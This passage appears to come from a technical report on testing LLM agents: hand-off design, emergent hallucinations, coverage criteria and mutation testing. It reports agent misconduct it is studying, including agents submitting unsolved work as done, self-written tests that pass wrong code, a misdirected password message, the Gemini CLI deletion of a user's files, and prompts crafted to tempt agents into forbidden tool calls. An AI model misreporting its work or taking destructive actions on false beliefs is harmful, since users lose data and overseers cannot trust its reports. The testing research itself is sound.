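Weng and colleagues distinguish three strengths of requirement. A program can ask the model to comply, check the reply in code, or withhold the ability to break the rule. If a contract exists only in a prompt, the next component can't rely much on it, because the model may not comply.

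### Typed hand-offs and fewer tools

A typed hand-off replaces free text between components with a record whose fields have fixed formats. The shop's planner could return an order number, one action from a list and an amount between one cent and $100. Differently worded plans for the same refund would become the same record, so the executor would no longer depend on the planner's wording. Vague wording had lowered the executor's success to 90.4%.

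However, the planner can express only what the record's format allows. If a customer wants half the price back and a new lid, the planner must either choose an action that does not fit the request or stop. Strict formats also cause failures. In Chen and colleagues' courier task, wrongly specified action parameters accounted for 22.7% of the agents' failures.

A format check cannot guarantee that the content is true, because false values can have the same format as true ones. The shop's refund field accepts 10,000 amounts, but only $40.00 is right for the broken kettle. A valid order number can belong to another customer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the check was the Lean compiler, which is far stricter than the checks most agents have. With every tool switched on, 89.5% of the translations compiled but only 60.5% were faithful, so nearly a third of those that compiled had the wrong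 meaning. If the executor treats a false record that passed its format check as fact, the error becomes a false belief that neither component's own tests would reveal.

The harness can also give each subtask only the tools it needs. Suppose the first subtask can only look up the order and the policy, the second can only look up the order and issue a refund, and the third can only send a message. With up to five calls each, the subtasks have 63, 63 and 6 possible call sequences, so one plan has 63 × 63 × 6 = 23,814 behaviours instead of 2.5 × 10⁹. The agent cannot issue a refund during the third subtask, however the plan is worded, because the refund tool is missing. For the same reason, an agent that notices a wrong refund while writing to the customer cannot correct it.

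### Fresh context for each subtask

The executor can also start each subtask with only the hand-off record in its context. Earlier steps can then affect a subtask only through that record and the state of the payment system. For given records and payment system states, the tester can examine the three subtasks separately, which requires 3 × 1,365 = 4,095 sequences instead of 1,365³.

Weng and colleagues used this design in their study. The agent that listed the requirements worked in a separate context from the agent that read the code, because an analyst who reads the code first tends to overlook whatever the code leaves out. A shop could likewise show the reviewer only the request, the policy and the payment record, without the executor's reasoning.

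Starting with a fresh context discards useful information as well as misleading information. If the customer mentioned an allergy and the record has no field for it, the agent won't know about it in later subtasks. The agent may also repeat work. Li and Tao found that attempts at the database questions averaged 6.1 steps when each started afresh and 4.9 when facts from earlier attempts carried over. On questions about a large network of linked facts, the averages were 8.9 and 6.6.

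An empty context does not make the components fully independent. If the planner and the reviewer use the same model, they may misread the same policy in the same way. A false record also does more harm in a fresh context, because the executor no longer has earlier text that might contradict it.

### Caps on retries

Each retry depends on the record of a failed attempt, and a cap on retries limits how long this chain can grow. If the shop allowed one retry instead of two, its total would fall from 1.6 × 10³¹ behaviours to about 6.5 × 10²⁰. A cap also limits dependence between customers. Jarmak points out that unlimited retries from many runs add to the load on an overloaded payment system. One customer's failed refund then makes another's more likely to fail.

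A cap on an agent's attempts loses the tasks that a further attempt would have completed. Zhang and colleagues let their agent take up to 24 steps. It solved nearly half of the theorems within eight steps, continued to gain noticeably until about 14, and gained little after that. A cap of eight would have lost more than a tenth of the theorems. A developer can find where the gains level off only by running the whole agent, and that point will vary with the task.

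Even with a cap on the number of attempts, the attempts may not be independent. The third may copy an error from the second and return a wrong result in a valid format. The harness therefore needs a rule for what happens when the attempts run out, such as passing the case to a person.

### Checking results before passing them on

The executor's report is a poor basis for the next step. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs of coding agents on 50 tasks, in which one of the four models submitted its work every time but solved the task in only 44% of its runs. A harness can check the result instead. Before the shop's agent tells a customer about a refund, ordinary code can look for the payment and compare its amount and order number with the request. The message then depends on the payment system rather than the executor's report.

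Such a check needs a source of truth outside the agent, and it covers only what the developer thought to compare. The payment record can confirm that $40 went to the right customer, but not that the kettle was broken. The check can also reject a correct but unusual result, such as a refund split across two cards. A developer can use a second model to judge these cases, but that model's errors can then affect the result too.

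Checks at hand-offs also show how far the separate tests apply. Suppose the harness finds that 2% of the planner's subtasks don't refer to an existing order. The executor's tests assumed an existing order, so they don't cover these cases. The harness can block these subtasks before they reach the executor, or the tester can add them to the executor's tests. Otherwise, the executor's behaviour on that 2% is unknown.

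## Hallucinations that arise between components

A language model hallucinates when it writes something plausible that is false or that its input does not support. In the simplest case, the error arises in one call. If the shop's policy allows refunds for 30 days and the planner writes 90, a test of the planner alone can reveal the mistake. If the executor then issues a refund on day 60, it is acting on the planner's hallucination without adding one of its own.

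An emergent hallucination is a false belief or statement that results from how components pass information, and that testing each component alone would not reveal. A belief here is any statement in the agent's context or memory that its later steps rely on.

| Kind of error | Example in the shop | Component that fails its own test |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The planner writes that customers have 90 days | Planner |
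| Invention passed on | The executor issues a refund on day 60 because of the plan | Planner |
| Emergent hallucination | The agent denies that an order exists because it saw only part of the order list | None |

### An order on the second page

Suppose the customer with the broken kettle runs a café and has placed 34 orders. The search tool returns 20 orders at a time, oldest first, and the result does not mention that there are more. The kettle arrived six days ago, so its order is on the second page. The run then goes as follows:

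1. The executor reads the 20 orders, finds no kettle, reports that the customer has no order for one, and stops.
2. The reviewer rejects the attempt because the customer has received no answer. Its criticism repeats that no order exists.
3. The planner, with this criticism in its context, picks the plan for requests without an order.
4. The executor tells the customer that the shop has no record of the purchase.
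5. The reviewer sees only a summary, which states that there was no order and that the customer has been told. The policy forbids refunds without an order, so it accepts.

Every component could have passed its own tests. The search tool returned the first page of results, as its developer intended. The executor's test customers had only a few orders each, so any order missing from their results did not exist. The planner and reviewer received true reports in their tests. The false belief appeared when the true statement "none of these 20 orders is for a kettle" became "the customer has no order for a kettle".

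### Rerunning with one hand-off corrected

To find out whether a hand-off caused a false belief, a tester can return the run to that point, correct only the hand-off and let the agent continue. In the café case, the tester would replace the 20 orders with all 34. If the executor now finds the kettle, the belief depended on the incomplete result.

One rerun proves little because the model's choices are random. Suppose the original hand-off leads to the false belief in 80% of runs. A rerun then has a 20% chance of avoiding the belief even if the correction makes no difference. The chance that ten reruns all avoid it by luck is about one in ten million. The tester should therefore run both the original and the corrected version several times.

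Correcting a hand-off also removes a false belief that one component made up and passed to another. For example, if the tester changed the planner's 90 days to 30, the executor would probably stop issuing late refunds. The tester therefore also has to run the sender and the receiver separately through their own tests. The hallucination is emergent if both pass and the correction removes the false belief.

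Several different corrections may work. In the café case, the tester could correct the search result, the executor's report or the reviewer's criticism. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, give a rule for choosing among them. Let y(τ) be the result of run τ, y* the right result, and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) the result after correcting step t and continuing from there. The steps whose correction is enough to fix the result are

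H(τ) = {t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y*},

and the responsible step is the earliest of them. For the café, that is the search.

Sometimes no single correction is enough. If the customer's account also contained a false note that the kettle order had been cancelled, the agent might still refuse the refund after the tester corrected only the search result or only the note. Trying every combination of corrections is impossible for long runs. The shop's longest run has 59 hand-offs: 45 tool results, nine subtasks from the planner, three records for the reviewer and two criticisms for the planner. Correcting each one separately, with ten reruns each, takes 590 reruns, but there are 2⁵⁹ ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ possible combinations.

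Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test in *Tracing the Cascade*. Their agent answered 346 questions about proteins and got 141 wrong. One model checked the claims in each failed run against scientific literature and the web. Another replaced selected false claims with correct ones, and the agent continued from the edited step with its earlier context and memory restored exactly. If the answer was still wrong, the system tried other claims until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. It repaired 65 of the 141 runs, or 46%.

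Some of these repairs may have been luck. If a rerun without any useful correction had a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 67%. Feng and colleagues also traced 67% of the failures to flawed knowledge of biology, which a test of the model alone could reveal, so most of the failures were probably not emergent. Still, the experiment shows that testers can automate the reruns.

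### Results that leave something out

A tool may return only some of the matching records, cut off the end of a long output, or not report whether a command failed. The model receives only the text the tool returns, so if a warning is left out, nothing in the model's input shows that there is a problem.

In the café case, the tester can learn more by trying a smaller correction, such as adding the line "20 of 34 orders shown". If this line is enough, the model can handle incomplete lists when they are labelled as incomplete, and the shop only has to change the tool's output. If the agent finds the order only when it receives all 34, the model may have failed to use the line or had no way to request the second page.

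Such errors depend on unusual data, so tests can easily miss them. If 3% of customers have more than 20 orders, a random sample of 50 customers has a 22% chance of including none of them. A developer who invents test customers may give them all short order histories.

### Assumptions that become facts

A planner has to make assumptions because it writes the plan before the agent has looked anything up. It might write "refund the kettle under the 30-day rule". This is a reasonable subtask if a later step checks the delivery date, but the executor may treat it as confirmation that the date is within the limit and skip the check. Both components can still pass their separate tests, because the planner is tested on whether its plans suit the requests and the executor is tested only on subtasks whose conditions hold.

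Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, describe subtasks as a chain in which each one depends on the previous one succeeding. If the first subtask fails without reporting the failure, the second starts from a false premise.

The hand-off record could mark each fact as assumed or verified, and include the tool result that supports each verified fact. Ordinary code can confirm that the tool result exists, but deciding whether it supports the fact may require judgement. For refunds, it is safer for the payment tool to check the delivery date itself, so that a misread plan cannot cause a late refund.

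### A reviewer that sees the same evidence

A reviewer cannot catch an error that its evidence supports. Suppose 6% of the shop's attempts are wrong and the reviewer catches 90% of wrong attempts when its evidence is sound. If the evidence were always sound, the reviewer would miss errors in 0.6% of all attempts. But suppose a third of the wrong attempts result from false evidence that the reviewer also receives. It misses all of these, which make up 2% of all attempts, and a tenth of the other 4%. In total, it misses errors in 2.4% of all attempts, four times as many as when the evidence is always sound.

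To check the café's order, the reviewer would need a different source, such as the order number in the customer's confirmation email. Giving it the full record instead of a summary would not help, because the record contains only the first page of results. Letting it repeat the search with the same tool would not help either.

Reviewers also miss errors that the full record does contain. Liu and colleagues asked 13 models to judge whether the final answers in 693 agent runs were right. GPT-5 judged 70.6% of the runs correctly, compared with 49.5% for random guessing. These runs were harder than usual because they excluded any on which four models agreed about both the verdict and the responsible step. A reviewer would probably do better on ordinary runs, but it could still approve many wrong results.

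### False lessons in memory

An agent with reflection may save its mistake as advice. After the café's request, it might save "This customer has no kettle order. Do not search again." If the developer later repairs the search tool, the advice will still be in memory and may keep the agent from using the tool.

Lin and colleagues write the agent's next belief as

bₜ₊₁ = L(bₜ, mₜ₊₁, aₜ, rₜ, oₜ₊₁),

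where b is the belief, m the memory, a the last action, r the feedback and o the new observation. A false entry in m can therefore influence every later belief, even when the new observation is correct. In Li and Tao's database experiment, reflections led agents to repeat a search for a table whose name was already in their context, so correct facts do not necessarily prevail over saved instructions.

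This also affects the rerun test, where both the search result and the saved advice need correcting. If the tester corrects only the search result, the agent may deny the order again, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the search did not cause the error.

### Earlier errors that make new ones likelier

Errors in the context can lead to new errors, even on later steps that do not depend on the earlier answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* calls this self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 of a running sum when all the earlier answers were right. They did worse when the experimenters planted errors, so the length of the context could not explain the drop.

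*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* suggests that a model is more likely to make a mistake when its context is already full of them, because it was trained to continue text in the most likely way. It also reports this effect, called self-conditioning, in household tasks, online shopping and questions for a general assistant. Testing an executor on one subtask at a time with a clean context would not reveal it.

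The reasoning models' accuracy stayed stable, but a turn counted as correct if the model updated the total correctly, even if it started from a wrong total. Stable accuracy therefore does not show that reasoning removes false beliefs that the next step relies on. A model could reason perfectly about the café's 20 orders and still conclude that the customer never bought a kettle.

### How often agents act on things that are not there

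*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models hallucinate at risky moments in a run. It distinguishes three types of hallucinated action: those unfaithful to the task instructions, to the history of the run, or to what the agent currently observes. For example, an agent may exceed its instructions, repeat a step it has completed, or click a button that does not exist.

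The researchers ran agents in six test environments, including websites, office software and code repositories, and saved the full context at moments when something in it was likely to mislead the model. Every model received the same contexts and chose one next action for each at temperature 0. o4-mini then classified each action as faithful, hallucinated or in between. The table gives the share of hallucinated actions for four of the thirteen models.

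| Situation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-chat | DeepSeek-reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for information the agent lacks | 37.1% | 32.3% | 26.6% | 42.8% |
| An action did not have its expected effect | 20.5% | 38.5% | 45.9% | 36.5% |
| The goal is impossible | 45.7% | 59.3% | 60.0% | 34.8% |
| The instructions are unclear or misleading | 20.3% | 34.8% | 41.5% | 5.3% |
| The history contains repeated actions | 32.5% | 34.5% | 41.7% | 21.3% |
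| The history contains reported errors | 18.5% | 31.1% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| A pop-up appears | 15.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Overall | 29.0% | 33.9% | 36.2% | 25.7% |

In one case, an agent had to message several colleagues about their passwords. It tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and the chat with Mike Chen stayed open. The agent assumed the click had worked and sent Mark's information to Mike.

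These rates are much higher than they would be in an ordinary run, because Zhang, Sun and colleagues selected moments that were likely to cause errors. The judge agreed with human labels on only 76% of a sample of 160. The two DeepSeek models did not complete the test because some contexts were too long for them. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates are probably different.

The benchmark also excludes the café case by design, because each saved context had to contain enough evidence for a faithful decision, and the café's search result did not. *MIRAGE-Bench* therefore measures how often a model misuses an adequate hand-off. Emergent hallucinations from inadequate hand-offs would be additional.

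### Finding the component or step responsible

Lin and colleagues classify agent hallucinations by the stage at which they occur: reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication. They list 18 causes, such as putting subtasks in the wrong order. The classification helps a tester decide which component to inspect, but it fits the café case poorly because the failure spans three stages. The missing orders are a perception problem, and the executor's report is a communication problem. The plan for a customer without an order is a reasoning problem, but fixing the planner would not remove the cause.

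*AgentHallu* instead looks for the step that caused the wrong result. Ten annotators with expertise in AI traced each error to its origin in runs that averaged 7.6 steps. They judged from the record what a correction would have changed, without rerunning the agent. They initially agreed on the responsible step 77.9% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

Identifying the responsible step was much harder for the models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified it in 41.1% of the runs with wrong answers, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5's accuracy was 40.3% on runs of up to five steps but only 23.9% on runs of eleven or more.

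Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate. The five proprietary models found 11.6% of them on average. GPT-5 found 4.9%, which is below the 7.2% expected from guessing. These errors include leaving out a necessary call, which a reviewer can notice only by working out what the record should contain. A shop that asked a model to explain the café's refusal might therefore get a plausible explanation that identifies the wrong step as the cause.

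*AgentHallu* and the reruns by Feng and colleagues both start from wrong final answers, so they miss false beliefs in runs that end with a correct result. In a broader analysis, Feng and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. If the café's owner had ordered two kettles and the older one was on the first page, the agent might refund $40 for the wrong order, and a test that compared only the amount would still pass.

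### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move his files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, Gupta reported that the agent misinterpreted a failed command to create the folder and permanently deleted his files. According to Slashdot, Gupta could not find the folder on his desktop.

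The closest evidence is Gupta's own post, parts of which readers quoted in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* reports that a GitHub post by Gupta has since been deleted. In the quoted text, the agent wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread its later move commands as successful. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the agent was guessing after the files had disappeared.

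Gupta argued that each file had been renamed to the missing folder's name, overwriting the one before. He added that AI had helped him write this analysis and that he knew almost nothing about the Windows commands involved. Readers disputed his explanation. One pointed out that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name. Another noted that overwriting would have left one file with the folder's name, but the agent's output showed none. It is therefore uncertain how the files were lost, although the agent evidently proceeded as if the folder existed.

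Whether this was an emergent hallucination depends on what the model received after the first command. If it received an error message and ignored it, the hallucination arose in one call, and testing the model with that message could reproduce it. If the harness returned nothing, or something that looked like success, the false belief arose between the tool and the model. Rerunning the agent with the result changed to "the folder does not exist" would help distinguish the two cases.

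Gupta's account does not settle the question. The second explanation is plausible, because one reader described coding tools that did not show the model whether a command had failed, or that cut the output too short to be useful. In either case, the harness could have prevented the loss by checking that the folder existed before moving any files.

### When combining patterns reduces hallucination

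Passing information between components can also remove hallucinations. In the original ReAct experiments, Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons without tools. They examined by hand the reasoning behind 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each method. Hallucination caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. Among the right answers, 14% of the chain-of-thought runs contained invented facts or reasoning, compared with 6% of the ReAct runs.

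Since chain-of-thought answered 70.6% of the questions wrongly, hallucination caused wrong answers to about 40% of all questions. Searching Wikipedia seems to have removed most of this problem. But ReAct got slightly more questions wrong overall, because it introduced other errors. In 47% of its failures the reasoning was faulty, often because the agent repeated itself, and in 23% the search returned nothing useful. A false belief that began with a poor search result could have been counted in either group, so the zero recorded for hallucination does not rule out emergent hallucinations.

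The benefit may come more from the search results than from alternating between thoughts and actions. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested the effect of alternating in a household game. They rewrote the examples in the prompt so that all the reasoning came before the first action. Success rose for three of the four models, including GPT-4 (from 23.3% to 43.3%), and fell for Claude Opus (from 56.6% to 50%). In both versions, the agent saw the result of each action. The experiment measured success, so it gives only indirect evidence about hallucination.

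Reflection can likewise remove errors or confirm them. In Shinn and colleagues' programming experiments, the agent wrote its own tests and used them to decide whether its code was finished. Wrong code sometimes passed these tests, and the agent then submitted it. Suppose an agent is coding the shop's 30-day refund rule and counts the days from the order instead of from delivery. If its tests contain the same mistake, the code will pass them all. It is true that all tests passed, but the agent treats this as proof that the code is correct.

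Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that reasoning models are much better at correcting some errors. In the *MIRAGE-Bench* table, DeepSeek-reasoner hallucinated in 7.0% of cases where the environment had reported an earlier error, compared with 33.8% for DeepSeek-chat. But when someone asked for information it lacked, it hallucinated more often than DeepSeek-chat, at 42.8% against 26.6%. The comparison is uncertain because the tests were incomplete, but the pattern makes sense, because a model can reason about an error message in its context but has nothing to correct when information is missing.

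Telling a model to check itself is a weaker remedy than deleting the earlier history. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that such instructions did not fully remove self-conditioning in models without built-in reasoning, while deleting the history reduced it. A harness can keep the earlier history out of a review by starting it in a fresh context.

Even correct facts from outside the agent may not be enough to repair a failed run. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, corrections based on the literature repaired only 13 of the 36 runs that had failed because of a false fact, compared with 33 of the 68 in which the agent had the right evidence but did not connect it to the answer. Feng and colleagues suggest that false facts are harder to repair because later steps build on them, though with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

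### Whether these are only interface bugs

A software engineer would be largely right to call the café's missing order an ordinary interface bug. The search tool should have reported how many orders there were, and a small code change would fix it. The term "emergent" doesn't imply anything mysterious, and once the tester has found the cause, "incomplete search result" is the more useful description.

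In other cases, the interface works and the error comes from how the model reads a subtask, which can change from run to run. For example, the subtask "refund the kettle under the 30-day rule" has a valid format and names a real order, and a careful executor would handle it correctly. But if the executor skips the date check in 2% of such subtasks, a conventional test that joins the two components and runs once will pass 98% of the time. Rewording the subtask may lower the error rate without bringing it to zero.

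Repetition can also make a false belief look better supported than it is. By the end of the café's run, the missing order appears in the executor's report, the reviewer's criticism, the plan and the message to the customer. A reviewer that read all four could conclude that four sources agree, although they all go back to one search result. Ordinary programs can copy a wrong value into several places too, but they do not normally treat the copies as further evidence unless programmed to.

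Lin and colleagues claim more broadly that agent hallucinations often arise spontaneously within the agent's own cognitive processes. The café case does not fit that description, because an incomplete list from an ordinary database caused it. The narrower definition used here depends only on what tests can show. To find such errors, a tester has to run the components together on awkward but realistic data, such as a customer with 34 orders, or cut a tool's results short and see what the agent concludes.

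## Coverage targets that a test suite can meet

The shop agent again has 1.6 × 10³¹ possible behaviours when its components are tested together, so a tester needs a smaller target than every path. A coverage criterion can set that target as a list of parts to exercise, which grows roughly by addition while the number of paths grows by multiplication.

### Every branch instead of every path

Branch coverage requires the tests to take each possible step from one point in a program to the next at least once. Suppose an agent has to get to town and back. It can take the bus or cycle each way, and if one fails it tries the other. As in the earlier example, each journey has six paths, of which four succeed and two fail. The agent starts for home only if it has reached town, so the round trip has 2 + 4 × 6 = 26 paths.

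Covering every branch takes only eight runs. The outward journey fails in two of them. The other six each take a different one of the six paths home, and together they can cover all four ways of reaching town.

*How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016) counted the tests needed to cover every branch of the goal-plan trees whose paths Winikoff and Cranefield had counted. The tree with 62 actions has about 6 × 10¹² successful paths, but 78 tests are enough to cover its branches. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) raised the number of tests to 141 for that tree and roughly doubled it for larger trees.

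| Actions in the tree | Successful paths | Tests for every branch (2016) | Tests for every branch (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 78 | 141 |
| 363 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2,961 | 6,391 |
| 776 | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 808 | 1,585 |
| 627 | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 4,767 | 10,777 |

An automated test suite can meet even the larger figures. Although failure recovery accounts for nearly all the paths, Winikoff found that disabling it did not significantly reduce the number of tests needed.

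Winikoff cautions that branch coverage is a minimum even for ordinary software. It ignores what happened earlier, which is more likely to change the behaviour of an agent than that of an ordinary program. In the round-trip example, eight runs can cover every branch and still miss the case where the agent cycles to town and takes the bus home. That combination leaves the bicycle in town, although each journey works on its own.

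Language-model agents add another difficulty, because the model chooses the branch. If the tester could dictate the calls, four subtasks of five calls each would be enough to cover the 16 ordered pairs of the shop's tools. But the tester can only write customer messages and see which tools the model picks.

### Declared agents, tools and delegations

Some of an agent's structure is written in code, where a tester can list it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, do this for workflows in which several agents, each with its own instructions and tools, pass requests to one another. Their criteria require the tests to

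- reach every agent;
- use every permitted link between an agent and a tool;
- probe every forbidden link between an agent and a tool;
- use every delegation link, through which one agent passes a request to another.

One of their examples is an airline's customer service workflow. A triage agent passes requests to an agent that answers common questions or to one that changes seat bookings, and either can pass the customer back. This gives 13 items to cover: 3 agents, 2 permitted tool links, 4 forbidden tool links and 4 delegation links. If only the executor in the shop's agent may use the four tools, the same method gives 18 items: 3 components, 4 permitted tool links, 8 forbidden tool links and 3 delegation links (planner to executor, executor to reviewer, and reviewer back to planner).

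A forbidden link counts as covered only when the record contains explicit evidence, such as a refusal or a blocked call. A run in which the question-answering agent had no reason to change a seat does not show whether it could.

Ordinary code derives the list of items, and a language model writes a customer message for each one without naming the agent or tool. The harness runs the message and checks the record for the required step. If the step is missing, the harness shows the model what happened and the model rewrites the message, up to five attempts in all. In one case, the target was a delegation from a general assistant to a Spanish-speaking one. The general assistant answered the first three messages itself and delegated the fourth, which asked for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish.

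Kahani and Bagherzadeh tried this on ten workflows with 403 items. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, both wrote the messages and ran the agents. In the results for each workflow, the messages exercised 45 of 65 permitted tool links and 31 of 41 delegation links, but the paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48. Links close to the starting agent were easy to reach. Most misses involved several delegations in a row or agents with overlapping jobs. One workflow also listed delegations among its permitted tools, but the test harness could not call them as tools. A tester has to remove such items from the list because no message can cover them.

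Messages meant to tempt an agent into a forbidden call succeeded for 23 of the 248 forbidden links. Each success gives the developer a specific message to defend against. The failures on the other 225 links are weaker evidence of safety, because each link was tested with at most five messages from one small model.

Structural coverage is also weak evidence that an answer is true. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the airline's tools return garbled data, the agents still passed the robustness check, which required them to call the tool, avoid crashing and hide raw error messages from the customer. But the agents sometimes turned the data into a plausible answer.

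### What seeded faults showed

Mutation testing measures a test suite by planting small faults and counting how many the tests detect. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) planted 1,084 faults in the same ten workflows, one at a time. Some removed a delegation link, some connected an agent to the wrong tool, and some permitted a forbidden tool. Each test ran three times on each version. A test detected the fault if at least two of the three runs differed from the original workflow's usual behaviour.

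One test suite consisted of the full list of items, and three smaller suites imitated common practice. The table shows the share of faults that each suite detected under two criteria. Under the first, a fault counts as detected if the tools used, the blocked calls or the delegations change. Under the second, it counts as detected if a call to a forbidden tool succeeds.

| Test suite | Any structural change | Forbidden call |
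|---|---|---|
| Agents within two delegations of the start, with their permitted tools | 71.7% | 55.9% |
| Each agent once, and one tool for each agent that has any | 56.0% | 50.3% |
| A random tenth of the items | 48.8% | 40.1% |
| All items | 100% | 100% |

The full suite scores 100% because the count includes only faults that at least one of its tests could detect. The table therefore measures what the smaller suites miss and does not show that the full suite would catch every real fault. The full suite is also larger, with 13 tests for the airline against five for the suite in the second row.

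The smaller suites did worst on removed restrictions, detecting 19–28% of them by a change in the outcome or the order of steps. These misses matter less than the low rate suggests, because the agent still lacked permission to use the tool and could not make a forbidden call. Faults that turned a forbidden tool into a permitted one are more serious, and the smaller suites detected 49–62% of those. Tests of ordinary tasks pass despite these faults because an agent with too much access still completes the tasks.

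Some detections may be due to chance. If an unchanged workflow departs from its usual behaviour in 20% of runs, at least two of three runs will do so in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10% of cases, and the test will falsely report a fault.

### Harness code that depends on the model's output

The harness also contains ordinary branches that are not in any list of declared links. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how well developers test these branches in ten popular open-source agents, including OpenHands, Aider and OpenClaw. They looked separately at code that depends on the model's output, such as code that parses a reply, runs the requested tool or decides whether to retry. This code made up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches on average.

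The developers' own tests covered 41% of these branches on average and detected 34% of the small faults that Xiong and colleagues planted there. About 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran without failing. Coverage alone would therefore have overstated how well the tests detected faults.

Xiong and colleagues then randomly sampled 700 decision points in the model-dependent code and classified them by hand. The tests exercised every outcome at 25.6% of them, only some outcomes at 24.6%, and none at 49.9%. The rates differed depending on what the code was deciding.

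| Purpose of the decision | Number in the sample | Every outcome tested |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tool calls | 165 | 38.2% |
| Responding to tool results and other feedback | 87 | 18.4% |
| Recovering from errors | 51 | 17.6% |
| Coordinating the agent's work | 98 | 14.3% |

Planning, retries and review depend heavily on the kinds of code in the last three rows. Recovery multiplies the number of paths in the shop's agent more than anything else does, and recovery code was among the least tested in these projects.

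Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they follow explicit formats, whereas recovery and coordination depend on earlier events in the run. The results by type of check are consistent with this. Tests exercised every outcome at half of the 30 decisions that apply a policy, where a tester can often replace the policy function with one that returns "allow" or "deny". They did so at only 18.7% of the decisions that compare a size with a threshold.

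### Replacing the model with scripted replies

A tester can reach such branches by replacing the model with a small program that returns prepared replies. Three scripted rejections from the reviewer are enough to test whether the shop's harness stops after the third attempt. With a real model, the tester might wait a long time for three rejections in a row. A scripted test also gives the same result every time, finishes almost instantly and has no model fees.

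*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services used this method on an assistant for drivers. One test scripts the start of a conversation, in which the assistant checks the car and reports that everything is fine. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres, and the test checks that the model looks up free appointments and books one. The tests reached 96% coverage of the assistant's code, but the assistant, with 136 statements and 20 branches, was much smaller than most agents in Xiong and colleagues' study.

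Scripting also works for a large agent. Tests for the coding agent Kimi Code covered 83% of the branches in its model-dependent code, the highest share of the ten agents. Its developers had built reusable tools for producing valid model replies, whole sequences of replies and simulated servers. OpenClaw's tests covered 51%. They also used many simulated parts, but its developers had assembled these case by case.

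A scripted reply has to follow the same rules as a real one. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator, HarnessTester, that instructs a language model to follow the harness's data formats and order of calls. It raised branch coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 25 percentage points and found 88 previously unknown bugs, 69 of which developers confirmed. One bug, in the browser agent Browser Use, left a password inside a nested list readable in the saved history.

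HarnessTester did less well on known bugs. When Xiong and colleagues gave it the locations of 250 past bugs, its tests exposed 43. Seven other alarms were false, in one case because the scripted tool call lacked a required field. A test can therefore run the code that contains a bug without revealing it, and an unrealistic script can trigger an alarm for a bug that no user would encounter.

Even a realistic script cannot show how often the real model would give that reply, or whether the reply would be sensible. In the café case, a tester could script the executor's false report that the customer has no kettle order. The test would succeed despite the error, because the harness would pass the report to the reviewer as designed. Scripted tests would also keep passing after the shop switched to a worse model.

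Kohl and colleagues therefore use many cheap tests of single parts, fewer tests of how the parts interact, and a few full runs with the real model. They also point out that simulating every part in a test reveals little about how the real parts work together.

### Six tests for every pair of settings

Many agents have components that a developer can switch on or off. The earlier experiment had five (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection), which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. In t-way testing, the tests together cover every combination of settings for every group of t components. With t = 2, six tests are enough for the five components.

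| Test | Planning | Tool use | Memory | Structured reasoning | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | On | On | On |
| 2 | On | Off | Off | Off | On |
| 3 | On | On | Off | Off | Off |
| 4 | Off | On | On | Off | Off |
| 5 | Off | Off | On | On | Off |
| 6 | Off | Off | Off | On | On |

Planning and memory are both on in test 1, only planning is on in tests 2 and 3, only memory is on in tests 4 and 5, and both are off in test 6. The other nine pairs also get all four on/off combinations, because each component is on in test 1 and two other tests, and no two components have the same two other tests. Any two components are therefore both on in test 1, and each is on without the other in at least one test. At most five of the six tests have either component on, so at least one has both off.

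*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the smallest number of tests that covers every pair of settings. N tests are enough for up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) on/off options, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. Five tests can handle C(4, 3) = 4 options and six can handle C(5, 3) = 10, so six tests would still be enough if the agent had twice as many components. If some pairs of settings are forbidden, for instance because reflection requires memory, finding the smallest set of tests becomes a hard computational problem.

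Covering triples takes more tests, but still far fewer than testing every combination. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives a set of 13 tests that covers every setting of every triple among ten on/off options, which have 1,024 combinations.

The six tests can miss a failure that needs three particular settings. For example, none of them has tool use and structured reasoning on with reflection off. This gap matters because the experiment with all 32 combinations suggested that the interaction between structured reasoning and reflection depended on whether the agent had tools. Running each test once also cannot measure an interaction effect and can reveal only failures that are obvious when they occur.

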